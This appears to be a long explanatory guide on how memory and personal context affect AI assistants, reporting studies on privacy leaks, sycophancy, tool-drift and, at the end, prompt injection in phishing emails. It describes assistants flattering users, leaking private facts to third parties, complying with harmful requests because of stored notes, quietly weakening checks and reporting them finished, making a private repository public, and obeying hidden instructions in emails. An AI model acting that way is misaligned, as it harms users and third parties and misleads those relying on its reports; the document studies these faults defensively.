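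Ana's partner showed her the medical letter so that she could help with appointments. The assistant serves that purpose if it gives a taxi company the hospital's address and the appointment time, but not if it gives Keller the diagnosis. Even facts that are hardly secret should be shared only where they serve a purpose. Ana's allergy belongs in a restaurant booking but not in a translation quote, and Keller's rates belong in Keller's invoice but not in an email to another client.

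Marking a note "private" or "not private" is therefore not enough. The assistant also has to consider the recipient and purpose of each message. Ana's permission to read her mailbox isn't enough either, because her partner hasn't agreed to anything.

The theory applies less to the other two faults. When an answer goes only to Ana, mentioning her allergy reveals nothing to anyone new, so all that matters is whether mentioning it helps.

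### Google's list of known errors

When Google launched Personal Intelligence, it published a list of errors that Gemini makes with personal data, and Venkatachary gives an example of each. The list is more useful when sorted by the step that fails. The assistant may miss or misread a source, draw a wrong conclusion from what it read, or keep using information that is no longer true.

| Example | Step that fails |
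|---|---|
| The user likes coffee shops, so a trip to Australia turns into a tour of them | Inference: the taste is real, but it shouldn't decide the whole trip |
| The user has a marathon coming up, so a question about socks brings only running socks | Inference: the request was about socks in general |
| The user bought heavy metal tickets for a brother, and Gemini suggests more concerts | Inference: the buyer isn't the listener |
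| Gemini recommends the sequel to a book the user has returned | Reading: it used the purchase and missed the return |
| Gemini treats an application deadline as past when it is still to come | Reading: it mixed up the dates |
| Gemini suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner | Updating: it never learned of the divorce |
| Gemini suggests a steakhouse a week after the user said "I don't usually eat steak" | Updating: it lost or overlooked the correction |

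Better search might fix the mistake about the returned book, since the refund is probably in the same mailbox as the receipt. It wouldn't help with the concert tickets, because the receipt is genuine and there may be no email explaining that they were a present. Sharing one household account for services such as YouTube makes this problem worse. The divorce may not be in any file either, or it may appear only in a lawyer's letter that the user would rather Gemini didn't read.

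Google advises users to correct Gemini in the chat, for example by telling it to remember that they don't eat meat. The steakhouse example shows that such corrections can fail. Venkatachary writes that Gemini overlooks corrections more often when the prompt is ambiguous. "I don't usually eat steak" is also a rather weak correction, and "Don't suggest steakhouses" would leave less room for error.

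Every error on the list occurs in one of Gemini's answers to the user. An assistant that drafts emails can also pass personal details on to a third person, which the list does not include.

### How often personal context spoils an answer

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured irrelevant details and narrowing with a test they call PRISK. They took some user profiles from Reddit posts and generated others. Each profile had ten attributes, including age, job, income, health and mood, and came with a set of generated past conversations. Thirteen models answered under four conditions: with no personal context, with the profile, with up to three retrieved passages from past conversations, and with both. The conversations touched on the subject of the question but contained nothing that helped answer it.

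To test for irrelevant personal details, the researchers asked questions that have the same answer for everyone, such as what causes the seasons. A language model graded each response, and a score of 100 means the response made no unnecessary reference to the user.

For narrowing, they combined 100 open requests for advice with 50 profiles. They pooled the options that appeared in all the answers to a request, marked the ones that would be useful to each user, and calculated how many of those the user's own answer included:

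$$\text{useful-item recall} = \frac{|C \cap A|}{|A|}$$

$C$ is the set of options in the answer and $A$ is the set that would be useful to the user. If ten weekend destinations would suit Ana and the answer she gets includes four of them, the recall is 40%. The table gives averages over the 13 models, and higher is better in both rows.

| Measure | No context | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
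|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from irrelevant details (0–100) | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Useful options included (%) | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |

Adding both kinds of context lowered the first score by 45.9 points and the second by 41.7. (A third score, for not siding with the user's opinions, fell even further.)

The profile caused nearly all the irrelevant details, probably because it was in the input for every question, whereas the system could skip retrieving past conversations. An assistant that adds a short summary of the user to every chat runs the same risk. But retrieved conversations did narrow the advice considerably, so a model can choose which towns to list based on Ana's job without mentioning it. The useful options left out also varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, in line with social stereotypes.

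Claude Haiku 4.5 explained gross domestic product correctly to a retired police officer, then compared it to crime statistics. It also answered a student's question about balance sheets and added that, with a new baby and money worries, she might consider counselling. How often such details appear depends heavily on the model. With both kinds of context, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6 for freedom from irrelevant details, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5.

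Real products may do better than these averages. Few assistants hold a complete profile that includes the user's mental health and current mood, and Claude leaves health out of its memory by default. The recall measure also penalises short answers, even when the user wants only three good ideas. But the models were also free to give short answers when they had no personal context, and they still included about twice as many useful options in that case.

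### What assistants tell other people

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested disclosure with ten invented people. Each had about 147 stored facts on topics such as money, health, housing and relationships, and about 46 messages to send, for example to a landlord or a loan officer. For an average message, about seven facts were necessary and 84 were inappropriate. GPT-5 labelled each fact from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it. The researchers scored only the facts on which all three viewpoints agreed.

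The tested model received all the facts and wrote each message five times. The *violation rate* is the share of facts that appeared at least once in a message where they didn't belong. *Completeness* is the average share of the necessary facts that a message contained. Both measures are needed because a model could avoid every violation by writing blank messages.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
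|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage because it supplied the labels. On the other hand, the test counted a fact only if the message stated it in full, so a broad hint about a divorce didn't count.

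The violations were obvious. One message told a landlord that the sender's nursing licence had been suspended. Another gave an emergency room the amount of a withheld bonus, and a third gave a human resources department the file number of a divorce case. More often, the model chose the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave a university's financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, along with 14% of the financial facts it shouldn't have had. Ana's message to Keller could go wrong in the same way, because he needs to know about the delay and the model might also tell him that the hospital appointment is the reason for it.

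Violations also build up with use. When GPT-5 wrote each message once, the share of facts it had disclosed wrongly rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. When it wrote each message five times, the share reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different attempts. In a further test, the researchers added more facts that didn't belong and kept the number of necessary facts the same. Violations rose steadily, while completeness didn't change. Even a note that Ana never needs therefore adds risk, because it can end up in the wrong email.

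The problem remains even when information stays in its source. *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, tested assistants that look up internal company information to complete office tasks, and found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%. If Ana's assistant searches her mailbox for the reason a job is late, it can find the medical letter even if it has never saved a note.

Disclosure has also occurred in a commercial product. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave Gemini invented personal details and then had it send email. Gemini disclosed stored details to an outside recipient at a rate of 31.9%. This proof of concept apparently used text written to provoke the leak, so the figure doesn't estimate how often leaks occur in everyday use.

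An assistant can give a fact away without stating it. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone asks a user's assistant to suggest a restaurant and doesn't mention diet. If the assistant favours vegetarian places, and later vegetarian catering, that person can guess the user's diet. Some systems condense a user's history into a compact profile and discard the original wording, which makes the text harder to extract. Li and colleagues could still infer part of such a profile from the assistant's choices. The defences they tried on individual responses left much of this information recoverable, and stronger ones made the assistant less useful. This trade-off is hard to avoid because personalisation works by letting stored information about the user affect what the assistant does. If a fact must not reach business contacts, it is safer to leave it out of the profile the assistant uses with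 them.

### Remedies that change what the model does with its notes

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to include only what was strictly necessary. It disclosed less, but it also left out more of what the recipient needed. Wang and colleagues had models consider, before answering, whether the personal context was necessary. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0, but its recall of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, far short of the 83.0% it reached with no context. So it is fairly easy to stop a model from mentioning Ana's job, but the job still affects what it suggests. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) also found that corrections after the fact helped only a little and often made the personalisation worse.

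A developer can also change how the notes appear in the model's input. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared one long list of notes with the same notes grouped under headings such as health, employment and finance. It tested seven models on 200 requests where notes from another part of the user's life could intrude, and on 100 where at least one note should help. Lower is better in both columns of the table.

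| Method | Answers affected by unrelated notes | Answers that failed to use a helpful note |
|---|---|---|
| All notes in one list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Notes under headings, with new headings where needed | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Only notes worded similarly to the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| All notes in one list, with an instruction to ignore them unless clearly needed | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Headings cut this leakage by 8.8 percentage points on average when the system could add new ones, and by 5.7 with a fixed set of eleven. They add very little work, since a model has to sort the notes only once and then place each new one. But nearly half the answers still went wrong. Headings also helped less than a one-off instruction, although the two work slightly better together. They help least with notes that belong in two places, such as Ana's allergy, which is a health matter but is also needed when she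 asks about food. The test used no more than 16 notes per request on average, so it gives little idea of how well headings work with hundreds.

Selecting fewer notes reduced leakage the most but also did the most damage. The system kept a note only if its embedding was close enough to that of the request, and the models then failed to use helpful notes in 71.3% of cases. For example, a request for a dinner menu may not be close enough to "I am allergic to all nuts" for the system to keep that note. A developer who selects notes strictly needs a separate rule that adds confirmed dietary constraints whenever food comes up.

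Training may eventually do more than either. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model leaked about 26% of facts after 48 of the CIMemories tasks. Once it had been trained on what to share in which setting, its leakage stayed below 5%. Training can also make leaks worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model trained to be more helpful may start volunteering remembered details, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Ana can't control either effect, but a company that adapts a model for its customers should repeat its privacy tests afterwards.

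### Compartments, questions and chats without memory

Grouping notes under headings still leaves them all in the model's input. A *compartment* keeps some of them out, so the model can't mention them even by mistake. Claude's projects work partly like this. If Ana had one project for clients and another for family matters, Claude wouldn't use one project's memory in the other.

Projects are less separate from other chats than they look. In the older version of Claude's memory, each project had its own memory space, apart from other chats. By November 2026, according to Anthropic, a project also draws on the user's account memory, which comes from chats outside projects. Claude can also refer to a project's memory in ordinary chats. If Ana has mentioned her partner's treatment in an ordinary chat and Claude has saved it, the note may be available when she writes to Keller from her "Clients"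 project. To keep the project separate, she has to turn off "Use account memory" on its page.

This setting is easy to misunderstand because Claude's search of past chats has a different boundary. A search from an ordinary chat can't find conversations inside a project. Ana might test that, find that Claude can't see her client conversations, and conclude that its notes are kept separate too.

Separation is less convenient for her. If the note about short emails came from an ordinary chat, her "Clients" project would no longer have it, and she would have to state the preference again there. Every fact that matters in several compartments needs a copy in each, and she has to correct every copy when the fact changes. That is a good reason to have two or three compartments instead of one for every client.

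An assistant can also ask the user before including a personal detail. Before it finishes a message to Keller, for example, it could show Ana that the draft mentions a hospital appointment and ask whether to leave that in. This suits contextual integrity because Ana knows what her partner would accept, while the assistant can only guess. If it asked about every personal detail, though, she would soon approve them all without reading, so it makes sense to ask only about sensitive facts and facts about other people in messages that someone else will receive. Even then, the assistant has to recognise that a fact is sensitive, and it won't ask when a choice it makes in the draft only hints at such a fact.

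Ana can switch memory off from Claude's "+" menu for a single task, such as the dialysis leaflet. Claude then doesn't use its notes, save new ones or search past chats. But the conversation stays in her history, where Claude can find it when it searches from another chat. If she doesn't want that, she can use an incognito chat instead.

Without memory, she also loses the notes she wants, such as those about short emails and her allergy.

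### Testing an assistant with and without personal context

Ana can run a small version of the PRISK test herself. She gives the assistant the same request, word for word, in two new chats, one with memory on and one with it off, and compares the answers. For the chat with memory off, she also disconnects apps and clears custom instructions, because turning memory off may not disable them.

Four kinds of request are enough to begin with.

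| Request | What to look for with memory on |
|---|---|
| A question with the same answer for everyone, such as "What does force majeure mean?" | Any mention of her work, health, family or mood |
| An open request, such as "Suggest places for a weekend away" | Good options that appear only with memory off |
| A message to someone else, such as "Tell Keller the translation will be two days late" | Any fact that Keller doesn't need |
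| A request that should use a note, such as "Plan a dinner for four" | A missing constraint, above all the allergy |

The dinner request is there because an assistant that ignores all its notes would pass the other three perfectly.

For the open request, Ana can count the options. Wang and colleagues divide the number of options in the personalised answer by the number in the answer without context. If she gets 12 different destinations with memory off and 6 with it on, the ratio is

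$$\frac{6}{12} = 0.5$$

To tell whether a ratio below 1 is a fault, she should look at the destinations that appear only in the list without memory. If they are all ski resorts and she has told the assistant that she hates skiing, it was right to leave them out. If four of them are places she would gladly visit, her notes are keeping useful suggestions off the list.

One pair of answers proves little, because the same request can produce different answers. If a fact leaks in one answer out of ten, three attempts give a 27% chance of catching it and ten give 65%, by the same calculation as for the weekly meal plans. Repeating the message to Keller more often than the others is worthwhile, because she can't take back a mistake once she has sent it.

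Claude saves notes as the user chats, so testing it with ten requests for weekend ideas while memory is on may produce a note that Ana is planning a trip. She should check the notes afterwards and delete anything that came from the test.

When an unwanted detail turns up, the cause is often a note worded too broadly, which she can narrow as she did with the allergy note. If she can't find the note, she can try the request in a separated project. If the detail also appears with memory off, the model may have guessed it from something she typed, so she should check the request.

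## Keeping the assistant's judgement independent of the user's profile

Keller complains that Ana mistranslated two terms, and she writes back that he should have sent a glossary. Then she asks the assistant whether she was wrong. The assistant, whose notes describe her as a careful translator who finds Keller demanding, says her reply was fair. It includes no irrelevant details and discloses nothing to anyone. But if it would have advised a stranger to apologise for the same reply, Ana's profile has changed its judgement, and she can't tell that from the answer.

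In Wang and colleagues' PRISK test, too, models sided with users' opinions more often once they had personal context. Such context can also affect whether an assistant refuses a dangerous request, or which settings it chooses when it operates software.

### How a note changes a verdict

A request rarely states everything the user believes or wants, so the model's answer depends partly on a guess about these things. A simplified way to write this is

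$$P(y \mid x, n) = \sum_{u} P(u \mid x, n)\, P(y \mid x, u)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $n$ is the set of notes, $y$ is a possible answer, and $u$ is a possible account of what the user believes or intends. A language model doesn't explicitly calculate this, but the formula separates two effects that are easy to confuse.

Suppose the assistant tells Ana she was wrong 70% of the time if she seems to want a frank opinion, and 20% of the time if she seems to want support. Without notes, it puts the chance that she wants frankness at 80%, so the chance that it tells her she was wrong is

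$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.60$$

If the notes lower the 80% to 30%, the result falls to 0.35. The notes may well have improved the guess about what Ana wants. The fault is in the second factor, which varies with $u$ even though whether she was wrong doesn't depend on what she hopes to hear. If that factor were the same for every $u$, the notes could change the guess without changing the verdict.

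Two studies found some evidence of such shifts inside models. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared how Qwen3-8B, a small open model, represents harmful and harmless requests internally. When they added notes about the user, the representations of harmful requests moved closer to those of harmless ones. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that notes about a user's personal habits changed a Llama model's internal state in the same direction as directly telling it to act that way. Each analysis used only one model, so the mechanism is plausible but may not explain every case below.

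### Agreement with the user

The most realistic evidence on sycophancy comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. They averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens of conversation each.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They had adapted the dilemmas from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of the cases the annotators checked.

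The models answered with no context, with a student's actual chats, or with a memory profile condensed from those chats. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
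| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore failed to criticise the user in about three-quarters of its answers. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect the instruction mattered more than the information about the student. Adding unrelated artificial chats also raised the failure rate for three models, including by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, so part of the effect may come from a longer input. GPT 5.1 shows that the increase isn't inevitable. The companies now offer newer models than the five tested.

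The researchers also asked two of the models to explain policies on ten political topics, and had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding a student's chats made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model could infer the student's politics from them. When the inference was very accurate, ratings were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale. This kind of sycophancy is especially hard for the user to detect because an explanation can lean towards the user's politics without containing a false sentence.

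*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. It tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a stored belief or trait could bias an answer that should be objective, and the median model failed 97.8% of them. But the researchers had searched for cases that caused failures, and they counted a model as failing a case if any of three attempts was sycophantic. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused the cases with six models and memory systems that retrieved only some of the notes. Gemini 3 Pro, which had failed every case in the original test, failed between 36% and 44% in this one.

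The difference in failure rates with and without memory is more informative than the absolute figures. Across the six models Zhang and colleagues tested, the failure rate averaged 19% without memory and 40% to 45% with it, depending on the memory system. GPT-5.1 again did best, with its failure rate rising from 2.5% to at most 8.5%.

### Judging how people feel

A profile can also distort a judgement about someone else. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. Each question describes a person in a situation, and the model must judge what that person most likely feels. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the right answer is joy. The user's life has no bearing on Kevin's feelings. To keep this true of every question, the researchers removed nine of the 42 because some annotators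 thought the answer might vary with a person's background.

Researchers invented two versions of each of 30 users, one with money and connections and one facing hardship, and put each profile in the model's standing instructions. Scores changed significantly for 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
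| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8% | 64.4% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Fang and colleagues emphasise the gap between the two kinds of user, which matters for fairness, but for two of these models the loss from having any profile was several times larger than that gap. With 33 questions left, each is worth about three percentage points, so the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about one question. In a further test on emotional advice, the same model gave worse recommendations to women and non-binary users than to men.

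If Ana asks how Keller probably felt about her reply, a note about her own money worries could therefore make the assistant misread him.

### Harmless notes and harmful requests

Guo and colleagues built a test called PS-Bench to find out whether ordinary notes about a user weaken a model's refusals. They had five memory systems write and retrieve notes from the conversation histories of ten invented users, which covered hobbies, work and plans. They then sent five models harmful requests from existing safety tests, with three retrieved notes or with none. The notes were truthful, and nobody had planted them to cause harm.

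In one example, notes about hiking led an assistant to treat a dangerous request involving fire as a question about campfires. Models complied with a larger share of harmful requests when they had notes. The smallest relative increase was 15.8%, from 23.1% to 26.8%, for GPT-4o-mini, and the largest was 243.7%, from 9.0% to 30.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The effect of the notes depended on their subject. When the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, compliance rose mainly for harmful requests on related subjects and stayed level or fell for others. This supports their explanation that a note makes a harmful request seem to have an innocent reason, since a longer input alone would probably have raised compliance more evenly.

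Compliance rose further when the researchers reworded requests to fit each user's life. With one memory system, a large Qwen model then complied with 29% of requests, compared with 11% without notes. The rate was highest, at 41%, for a user who had lost family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support. It was 16% for a user whose chats were mostly about daily routines. The study had only ten invented users, so this pattern is suggestive at best, but if it holds, protection is weakest for some of the people who need it most.

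### Settings the user never sees

An assistant that uses other software has to choose settings for it. Dabas and colleagues call it *tool-drift* when a personal preference changes such a setting in an unrelated task. In one of their scenarios, the user likes to skim novels, so the assistant runs a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue.

They wrote 105 scenarios covering five traits, such as impatience and thrift, in seven professional fields. For each one they measured the share of critical settings that changed for the worse compared with a run without notes:

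$$r = \frac{|D|}{|P^*|}, \qquad \Delta = r_{\text{biased}} - r_{\text{neutral}}$$

$P^*$ is the set of critical settings and $D$ is the set of those that got worse. Subtracting the rate for neutral notes removes any effect of having notes at all. If a task has four critical settings, and two get worse with notes about impatience but none do with neutral notes, $\Delta$ is 0.5. Across eight models, the rates were between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased notes and between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral notes.

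These are worst cases, because the researchers had a model rewrite each scenario up to four times to increase the drift. Some notes also shared words with the settings, such as "quick". When the researchers used notes without such overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues ran the same scenarios with a different scoring method and found an average failure rate of 39% without memory and between 61% and 76% with it.

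Memory systems can make tool-drift worse by storing a preference without the context it came from. A system might shorten "Skims novels on holiday" to "prefers quick results", just as it could reduce Ana's remark about emails to "Prefers brief answers". If Ana then asks the assistant to run the final checks on a translated contract, it may choose the fast option and report only that the checks are finished, so she would have to ask which ones it ran.

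Many real tools have settings of this kind. A scan by Dabas and colleagues flagged 608 of 6,062 publicly listed tools as vulnerable. They caused drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools but in only 3 of 50 unflagged tools. In one case, a model switched a code repository covered by health privacy law from private to public.

### Whether reading from files avoids the problem

None of these studies tested scoped access to a user's own documents.

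| Study | Personal context the model received |
|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | A whole chat history, or a profile condensed from it |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | All stored notes in the main test, selected notes in a further one |
| Fang and colleagues | An invented profile in the main tests |
| Guo and colleagues | Three retrieved notes |
| Dabas and colleagues | All stored notes, or notes that a memory system retrieved |
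| Zhang and colleagues | Retrieved notes |

Reading from files therefore doesn't by itself keep an assistant's judgement independent, since three retrieved notes were enough to weaken refusals. The content of the source probably matters more than where it is stored. A clause about fees reveals almost nothing about what Ana wants to hear. But if she asks whether she treated Keller fairly, a search of her sent mail may return the emails in which she complains about him, and these could bias the verdict as much as a note would.

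Scoped access lets the user choose a source that contains facts and few opinions. A folder of contracts is probably safer in this respect than a mailbox, but nobody has measured the difference.

### Remedies and what they cost

Models are poor at judging which notes about a user matter, so having them ignore the irrelevant ones is an unreliable remedy. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports an accuracy gap of 40% to 90% between mainstream models and people in deciding how a remembered preference should affect how they interpret a request.

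Most of the remedies in the table select notes or warn the model about them. The recall scores measure how well the assistant answers questions about past conversations, and higher is better.

| Remedy and study | Effect on the fault | Effect on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only notes similar to the request (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Sycophancy fell from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97% |
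| Have a second model choose the notes (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Sycophancy barely changed | The same failures rose from 19% to 27% |
| Warn the model about notes that could excuse harm, MemOS memory (Guo and colleagues) | Harmful compliance fell from 28.7% to 19.6% | Recall score rose from 44.2 to 44.9 |
| The same warning, A-Mem memory (Guo and colleagues) | Harmful compliance fell from 29.7% to 24.1% | Recall score fell from 30.0 to 24.4 |
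| MemGate, a trained filter (Zhang and colleagues) | Sycophancy fell from 33.5% to 31.5%, tool-use failures from 62.9% to 54.3% | Recall score rose from 38.9 to 40.8 |
| Retrain a small model to disregard profiles (Fang and colleagues) | Accuracy on emotions rose from 53.3% to 63.7% | Instruction following fell from 59.5% to 55.4% |

The strictest filter removed most of the sycophancy by removing nearly all the useful notes as well. MemGate is more selective. It multiplies each number in a note's embedding $v$ by a number between 0 and 1, and then compares the result with the embedding $q$ of the request:

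$$\text{score} = \frac{q \cdot (v \odot g)}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert v \odot g \rVert}$$

A small network calculates these multipliers, listed in $g$, for each pair of request and note. They can lower the rank of a note about impatience when the task is a contract check, and calculating them adds only about a tenth of a second to each search. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini with OpenClaw, a personal assistant program. The improvement was far larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose tool-use failure rate fell from 77–91% to under 29%, close to its rate without memory.

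MemGate did little to reduce GPT-4o-mini's sycophancy, probably because the user's belief is often relevant to the question. A note that Ana finds Keller demanding is about Keller, so a relevance filter can correctly keep it when she asks about him. The model needs to see the note without treating her opinion as evidence. The best prompt in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests included an instruction never to treat the user's subjective beliefs as factual truth. It balanced reducing sycophancy and keeping memory useful better than a prompt that discouraged nearly all use of notes.

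The warning that Guo and colleagues tested may do more harm than their scores suggest. Under their template, the model is supposed to refuse first when a request expresses psychological distress or seeks something harmful. It could then refuse a user who writes that life feels pointless, and a test of recall wouldn't detect that harm.

A developer could also separate the two steps in the formula above, so that the model first answers the factual or moral question without the notes and then uses them to adjust the length and examples. Jain and colleagues suggest a similar approach to detecting sycophancy, comparing the model's answers with and without context. Separating the steps requires at least one extra run of the model, and it fails when the answer depends on a fact in the notes, such as an allergy.

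Ana can do the same by asking her question about Keller with memory off. She can also describe the exchange without saying which side she was on. Her notes will bias the assistant's judgement less if they record instructions such as "Prefers short emails" and leave out her opinions of clients.

### What a profile may change

Ana's profile should be able to change the format, depth, examples and defaults of an answer. An explanation of a liability clause can be short, skip terms she knows, use a translation job as its example and give amounts in euros. But the assistant should give her and Keller the same meaning for the clause, apply the same limits on dangerous help, and be equally willing to tell either of them that they have made a mistake.

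Some facts about a user change the right answer. A walnut tart is safe for most people but dangerous for Ana, so an assistant that takes her allergy into account isn't being sycophantic. One way to tell appropriate adaptation from sycophancy is to ask whether a stranger who stated the same fact in the request should get the same answer. A stranger with a nut allergy should get the same warning, while one who says she is a careful translator should still be told that two terms are wrong.

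The companies' rules broadly follow this division. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI has written since 2025 that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases an objective question. The assistant may acknowledge the user's view, but shouldn't change its position just to agree. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), users can ask for harsh feedback without any softening, and Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". The constitution also sets a few limits that no user can remove. The tests above show that publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it.

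*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposed three levels of control. The law sets restrictions that nobody can switch off, the provider adds its own rules, and users adapt the model within what remains. This scheme is clearer about who decides on dangerous requests than about whether the assistant must be candid, since flattering a user about her translations is legal and a provider could easily permit it.

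There is a serious case for giving users more control than this. Adults choose friends who encourage them and newspapers that share their politics, and it isn't obvious why a software company should decide how much disagreement they need. A nurse may be tired of warnings written for the general public. Jain and colleagues accept that removing all sycophancy could also remove forms of empathy that users value.

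The reply is strongest where the user hasn't knowingly made the choice. Ana knows how to take encouragement she asked for before a difficult call, but if the system infers from her chats that she dislikes criticism, she will read its later praise as an honest assessment. Other people may also be harmed, as Keller is if the assistant assures Ana that his complaint is baseless. A note that someone is a nurse only records what that person typed, so it can justify more technical language more easily than dangerous help.

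It therefore seems reasonable to let users request a supportive tone or an argument for one side, as long as the assistant says that this is what it is providing. A stored preference shouldn't turn every later assessment into encouragement without the assistant telling the user. Users should also be able to reduce personalisation for a single question, as Jain and colleagues recommend.

### Whether commercial incentives favour flattery

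Critics of personalised assistants often suspect a commercial motive. A company earns more when users come back, and people like to be agreed with. Memory lets an assistant learn what each user likes to hear, so if the company tunes the assistant to bring users back, the assistant could use remembered preferences to please them instead of advising them well.

Some of these steps have support. Jain and colleagues cite research that attributes sycophancy to training on people's preferences, because users favour answers that affirm them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. It also said that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence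 of a broad effect.

That episode shows how a measure of approval can produce flattery that no one intended. It also counts against the strongest form of the argument, because users complained and OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it. A company that sells advice has reason to worry about a reputation for bad advice, particularly among customers who pay for accurate work.

The test results don't fit a simple commercial explanation either. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2, a commercial model, had the lowest sycophancy rate, at 59%, while several openly released models failed nearly every case. In Jain and colleagues' study, unrelated chats made some models more agreeable even though the chats contained no preferences to exploit. Weak training against sycophancy would explain both results, even if developers had no plan to increase engagement.

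None of these studies measured whether sycophantic answers bring users back, or whether companies choose memory features for that reason. Companies could check by measuring how often users return and how accurate the advice is, with memory on and with it off. Until they publish such figures, the incentive to keep users coming back is a good reason for outside testing, but there is little direct evidence that it has shaped what assistants remember.

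## Protecting files and notes from planted instructions

The notes that weakened models' refusals were true, and nobody had planted them. But other people write much of what is in Ana's mailbox, and anyone who has her address can add text to it. Prompt injection is possible because an assistant that reads her mail also reads that text.

### Why a stranger's text can work as an instruction

When Ana asks for a summary of today's mail, the model's input contains the developer's instructions, her request and the emails. Course slides from UT Austin describe the user's request and an attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens" in one context. A developer can mark where each email begins and ends and train the model not to obey text inside the marks. But the model still has to infer from the words which requests to follow, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

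Ignoring every request in an email wouldn't work well either. If Keller writes "please invoice our Berlin office from now on", Ana probably wants the assistant to do that. But if someone pretending to be Keller sends the same request, Ana could lose a month's income.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks that swindlers use on people. In 2025, outside researchers wrote an attack email that looked like routine office business. It worked 50% of the time in testing when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. Filters that screen incoming text usually miss such emails, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

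Criminals have started to use the method too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports on a campaign that Barracuda, a security company, analysed in October 2026. Each email contained a lure for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant that summarises the inbox. In another of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice email made the assistant falsely list changing a supplier's payment details as an urgent task. Ana could lose money this way even if her assistant is safe, because Keller's assistant might give him the wrong account for her invoices. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

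How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Gemini 4 Argon and in 94.3% of cases against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia. In Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser assistant, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

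Safeguards around the model also help. Anthropic reports that in its Chrome extension, newer safeguards cut the success rate of attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, from 8.0% to 1.4%.

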